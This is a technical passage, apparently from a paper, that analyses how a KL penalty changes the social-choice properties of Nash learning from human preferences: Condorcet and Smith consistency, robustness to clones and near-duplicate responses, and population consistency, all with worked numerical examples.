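| 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

A heavy penalty makes the equilibrium follow the Borda scores, which are 0.133 for b and 0.067 for a. Response b's score comes from its unanimous win over c. That win would stop counting if c almost disappeared from the policy, but a heavy penalty prevents this. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding broad acceptability over success in direct contests. Response b fits that description because no annotator ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank a last. Some people will prefer b for that reason. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic complaint that the rule favours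 bland answers over distinctive ones that some annotators love and others dislike.

The threshold depends on how narrow the majority is. In this example it is 0.433, which is a heavy penalty, and the winner already has a comfortable lead at τ = 0.1. If 51 of 100 annotators rank a, b, c and the other 49 rank b, c, a, the same calculation gives a tie at the policy (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and a threshold of about 0.08.

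### What the winner keeps

Some weaker guarantees hold for any number of responses. Let w be a Condorcet winner and m its smallest margin over any other response.

The regularized equilibrium π gives the Condorcet winner w more probability than the reference policy μ does, for every μ and every τ. By the identity in the last section, log(π(w)/μ(w)) is w's average margin divided by τ, plus KL(π‖μ). The average margin is positive because w beats every other response and π always puts some probability on other responses, so π(w) is greater than μ(w). But other responses may gain more than w. At τ = 1 in the five-annotator example, the winner a rises from 0.333 to 0.359 while b rises to 0.372.

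There is also a limit on how much probability the winner can lack. When π draws w, w ties with it, and when π draws anything else, w wins by at least m. The winner therefore beats π by at least m(1 − π(w)). The last section showed that w cannot beat π by more than τ log(1/μ(w)). Putting the two together,

1 − π(w) ≤ (τ/m) log(1/μ(w)).

The winner is guaranteed more than half the probability when τ is below m/(2 log(1/μ(w))). For the 60–40 majority with μ(a) = 0.01, this bound is about 0.011, half the true threshold of 0.022. The bound is conservative, but a developer can compute it without solving for the equilibrium.

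When τ is small, the shortfall is much smaller than this bound. Write ε for 1 − π(w). Any other response has an average margin lower than w's by at least m − ε/2: it loses to w by at least m, and only the fraction ε of opponents other than w can make up any of the difference. Putting this into the equilibrium equation and adding up over all the other responses gives

ε ≤ (1/μ(w)) exp(−m/τ) exp(ε/(2τ)).

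The earlier bound keeps ε/τ below a constant, so the last factor stays bounded as τ falls. For fixed margins and a fixed reference policy, the shortfall therefore vanishes like exp(−m/τ).

When τ is small, the policy almost always produces w, so every other response is compared almost only with w, and the two-response formula closely approximates its odds against w. In the five-annotator example at τ = 0.01, b and c each have a probability of about 0.00005, close to exp(−10). They are almost equally rare, even though every annotator prefers b to c, because both lose to a by 0.1 and are rarely compared with anything else.

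This is faster than in the budget example, where there is no Condorcet winner and the errors in the probabilities of A, B and C shrink only in proportion to τ. A small KL penalty distorts the equilibrium least on prompts where one response beats all the others by a clear margin.

### Close majorities

The guarantee above applies as τ is lowered with the margins held fixed. But a developer has to choose τ before seeing every prompt, and no single τ works for all of them. In the two-response formula, π(a) approaches μ(a) as the margin M(a, b) approaches zero, so for any fixed τ, a response preferred by a narrow enough majority ends up barely above its reference probability. The only guarantee that covers every Condorcet winner is the first one, that π(w) is greater than μ(w).

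A small electorate keeps the majority margin from being very small. If the number of annotators N is odd and everyone's ranking is strict, the narrowest possible majority wins by one vote, a margin of 1/(2N). That minimum is 0.1 for five annotators and about 0.005 for 101. A developer who knew N and μ could substitute 1/(2N) for m in the bound and find a τ small enough for every set of rankings. But Nash learning takes its margins from a neural network, which can output a preference probability as close to one half as 0.5001, so no minimum margin is guaranteed.

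*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the unpenalized game. It assumes that no two responses tie, and argues that more precise comparison can always settle a tie. If there are two responses and a closer comparison finds that 50.1 per cent of people prefer *a*, the outcome of the unpenalized game changes from undetermined to *a* every time. In the penalized game at τ = 0.1, the same finding adds 0.01 to *a*'s log-odds, which is too little to notice.

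The same paper shows that the unpenalized game depends little on the size of majorities. It replaces the payoff P(y, z) with Ψ(P(y, z)), where Ψ is any function from preference shares to payoffs, and finds exactly which functions keep Condorcet consistency. Ψ must give a minority share (below 1/2) a lower payoff than a tie, and a majority share at least the payoff of a tie. It need not be increasing. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, since a preference model can get the size of every majority wrong and still lead to the right winner, provided it gives exact ties when a response is compared with itself and puts each majority on the correct side of 1/2.

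The regularized equilibrium lacks that robustness. Suppose the preference model is underconfident and estimates a 60–40 majority as 52–48. The unregularized equilibrium doesn't change, but with μ(a) = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, the regularized equilibrium's probability of a falls from 0.60 to 0.027. Shrinking every margin to a fifth of its size has the same effect as multiplying τ by five, so a badly calibrated preference model changes the effective strength of the penalty even when τ is fixed.

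A developer can also use Ψ to help the winner. One option that meets the condition is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), the payoff that Ye and colleagues study. It raises the payoff for a 60–40 majority from 0.1 to 0.405, but payoffs for narrow majorities are still near zero, so the problem remains.

Flattening the payoff does remove it. Score every majority win as 1/2 and every loss as −1/2, whatever the percentages. Shi and colleagues use a step function of this kind as an example and prove that it keeps Condorcet consistency in the unpenalized game. With the penalty, the derivation above still applies, and m is now 1/2 for every Condorcet winner:

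1 − π(w) ≤ 2τ log(1/μ(w)).

The result no longer depends on the margins, so a single τ works for all electorates without ties, provided that μ(w) isn't too small. If μ(w) is at least 0.01 and τ is 0.01, every Condorcet winner gets at least 90 per cent of the probability.

Flattening also solves the problem with uniform references. In the flattened game, the average margin of a Condorcet winner w exceeds that of any other response y by at least (π(w) + π(y))/2, so w is the most likely response when μ is uniform, whatever the value of τ. This agrees with a remark by Halpern and colleagues that many deployed RLHF systems reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward, which replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, so a Condorcet winner comes first because it wins all of its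 contests.

The drawback of flattening is that a 50.1 per cent majority counts as much as a unanimous one, and a slight error in the preference model near 50 per cent can reverse a result. Flattening also changes the answer when there is no Condorcet winner. In the budget example, the unpenalized equilibrium becomes an even three-way split between A, B and C, whereas the maximal lottery gives C a probability of two-thirds.

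### The Smith set

When no single response beats all the others, there may still be a group whose members each beat every response outside it. The smallest such nonempty group is the Smith set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. If red, blue and green beat each other in a cycle and all of them beat yellow, the Smith set is red, blue and green. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the responses always divide into layers, each of which is either a single response or a majority cycle. Every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one, and the top layer is the Smith set.

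A method is Smith consistent if it uses only responses from the Smith set. Liu and colleagues prove that the unpenalized equilibrium has this property when there are no ties, and Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs preserve it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Smith consistency adds one condition to those for Condorcet consistency. The payoff for a win must be exactly as far above the payoff for a tie as the payoff for the corresponding loss is below it.

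Their proof uses two cycles of three responses, with every member of the first cycle beating every member of the second. Suppose a wide win adds far more to a player's payoff than a wide loss subtracts. The player's average payoff can then be higher when both responses come from the same cycle than when the player narrowly beats a response from the weaker cycle. The first player tries to match the opponent's cycle and the opponent tries to avoid a match, so both players use both cycles, and the weaker one appears in the solution. Shi and colleagues warn that this matters in practice, because several preference models now in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee that P(y, z) and P(z, y) sum to 1.

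With the KL penalty, responses outside the Smith set keep some probability, so exact Smith consistency fails for the same reason as Condorcet consistency. The weaker guarantee does not carry over to the Smith set, whose total probability is not always higher than under the reference policy.

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 60–40. A fourth option, d, loses to all three by 50.1–49.9, which could happen if 49.9 per cent of annotators ranked d first and the rest ranked it last. The Smith set is a, b and c. At τ = 0.01 the equilibrium is as follows.

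| | a | b | c | d | a, b and c together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.524 | 0.175 | 0.017 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| Equilibrium at τ = 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The Smith set has lost probability, and the most likely response is now d, which loses to every other response. This happens because responses in the cycle lose to each other. Response c beats a, which was common under μ, so c grows from under 2 per cent to 20 per cent. Once c is that common, a and b each lose to the equilibrium policy by an average of 0.0096. Response d is outside the cycle and loses by only 0.0006.

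The annotators' slight preference for the group over d adds 0.001/τ = 0.1 to the group's log-odds. Changing how probability is split inside the group subtracts 0.62, the KL divergence between the new split and the old one. A Condorcet winner is a Smith set with one member, so it has no internal split to change and can't lose log-odds this way. A uniform μ doesn't prevent this loss in larger sets, because the equilibrium can favour some members of the cycle over others whenever the margins inside it are uneven.

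A bound like the one for Condorcet winners still holds. Let q be a maximal lottery of the unpenalized game and let m now be the smallest margin by which a member of the Smith set beats an outsider. Every response that q uses is in the Smith set, and q never loses, so it beats π by at least m times the probability that π puts on outsiders. The formula for policies in the last section says that q can't beat π by more than τ KL(q‖μ). Therefore

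probability outside the Smith set ≤ (τ/m) KL(q‖μ).

The probability of choosing an outsider approaches zero as τ does. In the example, m is 0.001 and KL(q‖μ) is about 1.05, so the bound is uninformative until τ is below about 0.001. If d lost to the others by 60–40 instead, the bound would keep its probability under about 11 per cent at τ = 0.01.

Smith consistency is also weaker than it may seem. In the budget example, D's narrow win over B puts all four proposals in the Smith set, so a Smith-consistent rule could choose D. The maximal lottery gives D zero probability, and the regularized equilibrium gives it almost none at small τ, even though the axiom doesn't require either to avoid D.

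### Is it a fault to spread the probability?

Shi and colleagues discuss preference matching, a rival to the standard that a language model should always give the Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, a matching policy gives the first answer 51 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent. For more than two responses, preference matching relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward.

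The matching policy conflicts directly with Condorcet consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, so a Condorcet-consistent method gives it all the probability. Shi and colleagues also prove that no game in a broad class has the matching policy as its only equilibrium for every set of preferences. The class includes every game in which a response's payoff against itself is constant and its payoff against any other response depends smoothly on the ratio of their matching probabilities. They find other payoffs that do make the matching policy the only equilibrium, but these depend on the total number of possible responses, which nobody knows for a language model.

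The theorem covers games without a penalty. Shi and colleagues leave the penalized game for later work, but they suspect that regularization may be crucial because Xiao and colleagues achieved matching in RLHF by changing the regularization term. The result of Ye and colleagues answers the question in one case. With the log-odds payoff and the Bradley–Terry model, the equilibrium is the RLHF policy, π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), which is exactly the matching policy when μ is uniform and τ = 1. With the usual payoff, the equilibrium is close to matching at τ = 1/4 when majorities are narrow. For two responses and a uniform reference, a response preferred by 60 per cent gets a probability of 0.599, and one preferred by 75 per cent gets 0.731.

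So the penalty can achieve matching, which no payoff in that class can do alone, and someone who values matching may see the loss of Condorcet consistency as the purpose of the penalty. Without the penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues see this mixing as a way to preserve minority views. The penalized equilibrium always mixes, so varied output no longer shows that annotators disagree.

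The equilibrium also doesn't show how much annotators disagree, because in practice μ is a language model and is far from uniform. With the log-odds payoff and τ = 1, the equilibrium multiplies the matching policy by μ, so answers that μ rarely produces stay rare unless annotators strongly prefer them. With the usual payoff and τ = 0.05, suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer a to answer b, but μ(a) = 0.01. The equilibrium then chooses a only 7 per cent of the time and b the other 93 per cent.

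## Do duplicate responses change the outcome?

Adding a duplicate response doesn't change the outcome if the original's reference probability is split between the two. If the duplicate adds to their combined reference probability, their shared answer becomes more likely. Variants of unequal quality can shift the result in either direction.

Voting theorists study duplicates because of the spoiler effect, in which two similar candidates split their supporters and both lose. According to Delemazure's *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), Tideman proposed the axiom against this in 1987. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) remarks that clones hardly matter when people choose among restaurants, but that two chatbot responses may often be very similar.

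Brandl and colleagues define a component as a group of alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. The equilibrium depends only on margins, so the results below need only a weaker condition: all members of the group have the same margin against any given alternative outside it.

### Copies that share the original's probability

Replace a response b by several exact clones, and let their reference probabilities add up to the one b had. All the clones have the same average margin against the policy π, so the equilibrium equation multiplies each clone's reference probability by the same factor. Writing C for the group of clones and adding up over its members gives

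π(C) ∝ μ(C) exp((Mπ)(b)/τ).

This is the equation that b satisfied before it was cloned, with μ(C) equal to the old μ(b). The other responses' average margins depend on the clones' total probability, not on how it is divided among them, so their equations are also unchanged. The old equilibrium, with b's probability divided among the clones, is therefore an equilibrium of the new game, and it is the only one because the penalized game has a unique equilibrium.

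So clone consistency holds exactly here for every τ and μ. The clones share b's probability in the same proportions as they do under the reference policy. The argument relies on the penalty staying the same when b is split this way, which is true of KL but not of every measure of distance, as a later section explains.

### Copies that bring their own probability

Now suppose that the reference policy is uniform over a list of candidates, and that b appears on the list k times. The group's reference odds against any other response are k times what they were. With only two distinct responses, a and b, the log-odds of a become

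log(π(a)/π(C)) = M(a, b)/τ − log k.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer a to b and τ is 0.1. When each response appears once, a has a probability of 0.731. If the annotators' preferences stay the same but b appears three times, the probability of a falls to 0.475.

| Times b appears | a at τ = 0.1 | a at τ = 0.05 | a at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.980 |
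| 10 | 0.214 | 0.425 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.069 | 0.597 |

b's group overtakes a only when it has more than exp(M(a, b)/τ) copies. That means 3 copies at τ = 0.1, 149 at τ = 0.02 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore protects well against a few accidental duplicates but poorly against paraphrases, because an answer with fifteen places where either of two words would fit already has 32,768 versions.

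The effect is the reverse of vote-splitting, since copies help their group. This is true with any number of responses. Let π be the equilibrium before the copying and π′ the equilibrium after it, with the copies counted as one response. The calculation that proved the equilibrium unique now gives

(π′(b) − π(b)) log k = KL(π′‖π) + KL(π‖π′).

The right-hand side is positive, so b's group must gain. Other responses can gain as well. Listing green twice in the colour example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, changes the probabilities from 1/3 each to about 0.23 for red, 0.35 for blue and 0.42 for the two copies of green together. Blue gains because it beats green, which is now more likely. As τ goes to zero, the penalized equilibrium's probabilities for red and blue return to 1/3 each, as in the maximal lottery.

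When there is a tie, duplicates change the outcome even as τ goes to zero. If annotators split evenly between a and b, and b is listed three times, a gets probability 1/4 at every τ above zero and in the limit.

### Variants that annotators can tell apart

People usually prefer one phrasing to another. If the members of a component C don't all tie with each other, the penalized equilibrium fails both requirements of composition consistency, the one on C's total probability and the one on how that probability is split among its members. The equilibrium equation gives the exact size of each failure.

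Let s be the component's total probability under π. Let ρ be the split inside it under π, so that ρ(y) = π(y)/s, and let μ_C be the split inside it under the reference policy. Every member has the same average margin A from meeting outsiders. It meets other members with probability s, so its full average margin is

(Mπ)(y) = A + s (Mρ)(y).

Put this into the equilibrium equation and drop everything that is the same for all members:

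ρ(y) ∝ μ_C(y) exp((Mρ)(y)/(τ/s)).

This is the equilibrium equation of a smaller game that includes only the group's members, with regularization strength τ/s instead of τ. Because s is below 1, the penalty within the group is stronger than it would be if the game had no other responses.

For the group's total, add up the original equation over the members:

π(C) ∝ μ(C) exp(A/τ) Σ μ_C(y) exp(s (Mρ)(y)/τ), summing over y in C.

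The identity used earlier to find exploitability applies to the smaller game too, and it turns s(Mρ)(y)/τ into log(ρ(y)/μ_C(y)) − KL(ρ‖μ_C). The sum is then exp(−KL(ρ‖μ_C)), and

π(C) ∝ μ(C) exp(A/τ) exp(−KL(ρ‖μ_C)).

The component's odds are exp(−KL(ρ‖μ_C)) times those of a group of exact clones facing the same opponents. This factor is less than 1 unless the annotators' preferences leave the reference split unchanged. The odds fall because a policy that changes how it phrases an answer incurs a KL penalty but gains no advantage over an opponent that has made the same change, since two policies with the same split ρ tie on average whenever both draw from C. The cycle in the last section's Smith set example lost probability in this way because its three members form a component.

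In a variant of the two-response example, τ = 0.1, a has a 60–40 majority, and μ(a) = 1/2. The other half of μ is divided equally between two versions of b, b1 and b2. Both lose to a by 0.1, and every annotator prefers b1 to b2. Solving the two equations together gives b1 and b2 a combined probability of s ≈ 0.24, split about 77 to 23 in favour of b1. The divergence of that split from 50–50 is 0.152, so a's log-odds rise from 1 to 1.152 and its probability from 0.731 to about 0.76.

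The shift has two upper limits. KL(ρ‖μ_C) can't exceed log(1/μ_C(y)), where y is the group member least likely under the reference policy. That limit is log 2 here, so a's odds against the group can at most double. KL(ρ‖μ_C) also can't exceed sd/τ, where d is the largest margin inside the group. This second limit follows from the earlier formula for the equilibrium's margin over its reference, with τ/s in place of τ. For mild preferences, the actual shift is much smaller than either limit. If annotators preferred b1 to b2 by only 55 to 45, a's probability would rise from 0.7311 to 0.7315.

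Weakening the KL penalty doesn't always shrink the shift. Brandl and colleagues illustrate composition consistency with a response a that ties with both b and its variant b′, while two thirds of the voters prefer b to b′. They expect a's probability, one half for example, to stay the same however voters feel about b and b′. If the reference policy gives a one half and each variant a quarter, a gets about 0.52 at τ = 0.1, about 0.66 at τ = 0.01, and 2/3 in the limit as τ goes to 0. Response a gains because voters prefer one variant to the other, even though no more of them prefer a to either variant. Every mixture of a and b is a maximal lottery here, so the limit is one too, but which mixture it is depends on the preference between b and b′, and composition consistency is meant to rule out that dependence. When the maximal lottery is unique, the failure vanishes as τ goes to 0.

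The split inside the group fails the second requirement more clearly. If b1 and b2 were the only two responses, b1 would get 99.3 per cent at τ = 0.1. When the policy chooses their group 24 per cent of the time, b1 gets only 77 per cent of the group's probability. For an answer that the policy gives 5 per cent of the time, the penalty within the group is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so a unanimous preference for one of its two phrasings moves the split only from 50–50 to about 56–44. The penalty may keep a minority answer in the policy, but training does little to improve its wording.

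In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the unpenalized rule, maximal lotteries, to leaderboards of AI systems, where a developer can easily enter several checkpoints of one model. They prove that adding variants that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the weight of every unrelated system unchanged. Their proof covers a generalization of maximal lotteries that guards against shifts in the population. b2 is such a variant, but under the penalty, adding it changes a's probability in both settings.

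| Variant added to b (τ = 0.1, 60–40 for a) | a, if the variant shares b's reference probability | a, if the reference is uniform over the list |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| exact copy | 0.731 | 0.576 |
| version that every annotator likes less than b | 0.760 | 0.643 |

In the right-hand column, the inferior version still helps b's group, but less than an exact copy does. The log k from the extra entries and the divergence from the annotators' preferences partly cancel, leaving the entropy of the split ρ. An entry that the policy rarely uses adds almost nothing to this entropy.

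### Which case fits a language model?

A language model's reference policy is a distribution over strings, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its phrasings. If the model splits 10 per cent among a hundred wordings instead of putting it all on one, the answer still has 10 per cent. So the first case applies when annotators don't care about wording, and the third applies when they do. Having many possible wordings doesn't by itself give an answer the log k bonus.

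The third case is probably the usual one. Halpern and colleagues describe a model's probability as concentrating around a few semantic and stylistic modes, with one substantive answer appearing as paraphrases, reordered explanations, and longer or shorter versions. They treat annotators' preferences among these variants as minor and mostly irrelevant. If they are right, the divergence causes only a small shift. But annotators can have strong views on length or tone, and then an answer that the reference policy usually words badly incurs a divergence penalty for shifting probability to better wordings.

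In practice, the second case can return at two points. One is the reference policy μ. If the fine-tuning examples contain one answer in three phrasings and its rival in only one, a model that learns those frequencies will make the first answer three times as likely as its rival. The KL penalty then preserves that advantage, as it preserves the rest of μ.

The other is any method that computes the equilibrium over a finite list of candidates. If the list is a large sample from μ with repeats left in, a uniform reference over the list approximates μ, and an answer's number of entries correctly reflects its probability. Removing repeats would then be harmful, because an answer's weight would depend on how many distinct strings the sample happened to contain. The counts in a list assembled by hand or filled from several models have no such justification. An entropy bonus has the same problem,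 since it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

RLHF has a further source of sensitivity to duplicates. Because its reward follows Borda scores, adding copies of one response to the comparison data changes everyone's score, even when the reference policy stays the same. In Nash learning, an accurate preference model estimates the same P(y, z) however often other responses appear in the data. Duplicates can then affect the equilibrium only through μ. (A neural network that has seen one answer a thousand times may of course estimate that answer's margins better than the rest.)

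### Approximate clones

Real variants rarely have identical margins against every alternative. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters one would have to remove for all the rest to rank the two side by side. In one dataset, from deliberation experiments, groups of five participants ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. Perfect clones, which every voter ranks side by side, appear in 36.5 per cent of the 2,581 groups, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings. Perfect clones arise easily with only five voters and four statements. Delemazure finds none in 1,070 Scottish local elections with far more voters, even among candidates of the same party.

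Halpern and colleagues state that adding an approximate clone can change the maximal lottery, however precise the approximation. An example that Delemazure uses against voting rules in general shows why. Of 101 voters, 50 rank a, b, c; another 50 rank c, b, a; and one ranks a, c, b. Only the last voter ranks c between a and b, so a and b are near-copies. When only b and c are on the ballot, c wins by one vote and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. When a is added, it beats both b and c by one vote, so all the probability moves from c to a. In a larger electorate with the same structure, the single voter is a smaller share of the total, so a and b are closer to exact clones, but the lottery changes just as much.

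Delemazure uses this profile to prove that no rule can be fully independent of approximate clones if it follows the majority when there are two candidates. With four or more candidates, three well-known rules that are immune to perfect clones fail even a weaker version of this condition. But in the deliberation data, when at most one participant in five separates a pair in their ranking, removing one of the pair leaves the result unchanged in 83 per cent of cases under Ranked Pairs, one of those three rules, and in 71 per cent under Borda's rule.

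The KL penalty makes the jump smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives b and c probability one half each, and a takes half of b's share when it is added. At τ = 0.1, adding a lowers c's probability from 0.512 to 0.500. In general, if the copy's margins are all within ε of the original's, and the two tie to within ε, the other responses' probabilities change by at most an amount proportional to ε/τ, by a stability bound derived in a later section. Delemazure suggests roughly this kind of guarantee, in which a near-clone can change winning probabilities only slightly, as a way around the impossibility for randomized rules. Unlike the maximal lottery, the penalized equilibrium has this guarantee, provided that the copy splits the original's reference probability with it and annotators are nearly indifferent between the two.

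*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* argues that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. It seems to do so for near-duplicates, but the improvement fades as τ falls. At τ = 0.001, adding the same near-copy lowers c from 0.993 to 0.014, almost the full drop seen without regularization. With a uniform reference over the list, c falls from 0.512 to 0.333 at τ = 0.1, mostly because the list has one more entry, and voters' preferences contribute very little to the change.

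A small departure from exact cloning can also reverse the shift found for components, where b1 and b2 both lost to a by 0.1. A phrasing that beats another phrasing will usually do better against other answers too. Suppose b1 loses to a by 0.05, b2 loses to a by 0.15, b1 beats b2 by 0.1, and the two split b's half of the reference probability equally. At τ = 0.1, a then gets 0.707, less than the 0.731 it gets against a single b. If b1 and b2 both lost to a by 0.1 and b1 still beat b2 by 0.1, a would get 0.733. Variety in wording can therefore help an answer if the better wordings also win more often against its rivals.

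Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study near-duplicates in RLHF. They call a method robust if the change in learned rewards from adding a response approaches zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They prove that standard reward learning isn't robust. In a small experiment, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. They say this experiment, which used one prompt and simulated annotators, doesn't show how common the problem is.

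To fix this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. Near-duplicates then split a region between them. In their example, three points in a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third point raises the combined weight of the two from 0.375 to only 0.42.

The same weights could serve as the reference policy when Nash learning runs on a list of candidates, though Procaccia and colleagues don't propose this. In the illustration, the copied response's reference log-odds would rise by about 0.19, compared with log 2 (about 0.69) under a uniform reference. The protection would depend on the similarity measure. Halpern and colleagues make this point about the original method, which no longer has to detect duplicates but still needs someone to decide when two responses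 count as close.

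## Does a result shared by two groups of annotators survive when they are merged?

If two groups of annotators have the same regularized equilibrium, it is also the equilibrium of the merged group, for any μ and τ that the groups share. But the KL penalty makes exact agreement so rare that this guarantee seldom applies.

This property is called population consistency. Brandl and colleagues say one reason to want it is to stop a central planner from changing the result by dividing up the electorate. Borda's rule and the maximal lottery both satisfy it, so one might hope that the regularized equilibrium does too, since it moves from Borda's ranking towards the maximal lottery as τ falls.

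### The proof

Suppose two groups have margin matrices M₁ and M₂, and π is the regularized equilibrium for both. The identity used earlier to find exploitability gives, for every response y,

(M₁π)(y) = τ [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π‖μ)] = (M₂π)(y).

The middle expression contains no margins, so every response must do equally well against π in both groups. Now merge the groups, giving the first a weight λ, so that M = λM₁ + (1 − λ)M₂. For a fixed policy, average margins are linear in the matrix:

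(Mπ)(y) = λ(M₁π)(y) + (1 − λ)(M₂π)(y).

The merged group's value is a weighted average of two equal numbers, so it equals both. The policy π therefore solves the merged group's equilibrium equation, and since that equation has only one solution, π is the merged group's equilibrium.

In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025), the equation for the logits is linear in the preference matrix, which appears only once, multiplied by the policy. Korkmaz proves the same result for KL. But the equilibrium condition in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* is linear in the matrix for any fixed regularizer, so population consistency doesn't require KL.

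The regularized equilibrium also satisfies a stronger version of the axiom, which the maximal lottery fails. When two groups have outcomes in common, the stronger version requires the merged group to choose exactly those outcomes. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla from the colour example are joined by three people with the reverse rankings. Each trio has only one maximal lottery, which gives each colour probability 1/3. When the trios merge, every comparison is a tie, so every lottery is maximal. The penalized game has only one equilibrium, so merging can't add others. In this respect the penalty does improve the rule, as *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* argues more generally.

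### How often do two groups agree?

Two groups share a maximal lottery if it never loses to any response in either group, regardless of how much it wins by. If 60 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another prefer a to b, both groups choose a every time, and so does the merged group. With the KL penalty, at τ = 0.1 and with a uniform μ, the probability of a is 0.731 for the first group, 0.953 for the second, and 0.881 for the merged group if the two have equal weight. Under the penalty, two groups comparing two responses get the same result only if their margins are identical.

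Agreement can also disappear when the groups have the same maximal lotteries. Suppose half of one group ranks a, b, c and the other half b, c, a. In a second group, half ranks a, c, b and half b, a, c. An even split between a and b is a maximal lottery for both groups and for their union, but the penalized equilibria are different.

| τ = 0.1, μ uniform | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.444 | 0.523 | 0.033 |
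| Second group | 0.523 | 0.444 | 0.033 |
| Merged, with equal weights | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.039 |

Everyone in the first group prefers b to c, so b gains from any probability that remains on c. In the second group, a gains in the same way. By τ = 0.02, c has almost no probability left, and all three policies are within 0.0001 of an even split between a and b.

Both groups give c probability 0.033 at τ = 0.1, but merging them raises it to 0.039. Population consistency allows this because it applies only when the groups agree on the whole policy. The maximal lottery can change even more. Suppose two people in one group rank a, c, b and the third ranks c, b, a, while two people in another group rank b, c, a and the third ranks c, a, b. The maximal lottery gives all the probability to a in the first group and to b in the second, but to c in the merged group, where c beats both a and b by four votes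 to two.

Two groups with different margins share a regularized equilibrium π only if the differences between their margins average to zero under π for every response, that is, (M₁ − M₂)π = 0. With n responses, this imposes n − 1 independent equations on n(n − 1)/2 margins, so the groups that share a given group's equilibrium are a vanishing fraction of all possible groups. With three responses, the differences must form a cycle in which each pair's difference is proportional to the probability π gives the third response. Here is an example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ.

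| | Margin of a over b | Margin of b over c | Margin of a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.069 | 0 | 0.069 |
| Second group | 0.169 | 0.200 | −0.031 |
| Merged, with equal weights | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.019 |

All three rows have the same equilibrium, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The two groups' maximal lotteries differ, since the first group's puts probability 1 on a and the second group's has probabilities of about 0.50, 0.08 and 0.42. The two groups have the same equilibrium only at this value of τ.

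The 0.069 in the table is a rounded value of 0.1 × log 2, which is irrational, so no finite group can have exactly that margin. More generally, suppose there are three responses, both groups are finite, and μ and τ are rational, as numbers stored in a computer usually are. If the groups' margins differ, the differences are rational, and so are the probabilities in the only policy that can cancel them. For that policy to be an equilibrium, e to some rational power must be rational, which is possible only if the power is zero. The policy must therefore be the starting model, μ. So two such groups have exactly the same equilibrium only if their margins are identical or neither group moves the policy away from μ.

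### Groups that nearly agree

Requiring exact agreement is therefore too strict, but when two groups nearly agree, the KL penalty limits how much merging them changes the policy. Suppose each response's probability differs by at most 1 per cent, in relative terms, between the two groups' equilibria. The stability bound derived later implies that, at τ = 0.1, merging the groups with equal weights moves at most about 1.5 percentage points of probability away from either group's policy. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues used in their main experiments, the limit rises to about 16 points.

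The maximal lottery has no such limit. Suppose that in one group a beats b by 0.101, b beats c by 0.100 and c beats a by 0.099. In another group, the cycle runs the other way and every margin is 0.1. The two groups have almost the same maximal lottery, with probabilities of 0.333, 0.330 and 0.337 for a, b and c in the first group and 1/3 each in the second. When the groups are merged with equal weight, the two cycles nearly cancel, a beats both b and c by 0.0005, and the maximal lottery puts all its probability on a. In the regularized equilibrium with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the probability of a is only 0.334.

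### What the proof requires

For a shared result to survive, the merged matrix has to be an average of the groups' matrices, not a sum. Nash learning normally does this, because the preference model estimates the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Brandl and Brandt instead count votes in their 2026 note. The scale of the margins doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but in the penalized game, summing the margins of N annotators instead of averaging them has the same effect as dividing τ by N.

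For example, suppose that 51 of 100 people prefer a to b, and a second group of 100 splits the same way. With averaged margins, a uniform μ and τ = 0.008, the probability of a is 0.78 for each group and for the merged group. With summed margins, τ must be 0.8 to give each group the same result, but merging them then doubles the margin and raises the probability of a to 0.92. A developer might want this, so that a larger sample of annotators counts for more against the starting model. However, it also means that even copying every annotator changes the outcome.

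The groups must also use the same reference policy. Suppose τ = 0.1 and one group starts from a model that chooses a 90 per cent of the time, while 72 per cent of its annotators prefer b. The other group starts from a model that chooses a 10 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of its annotators prefer a. Both groups' equilibria are almost exactly even splits between a and b. The merged annotators are evenly divided, so their equilibrium is the same as the reference policy, which chooses a 90 per cent of the time if it is the first model and 10 per cent if it is the second.

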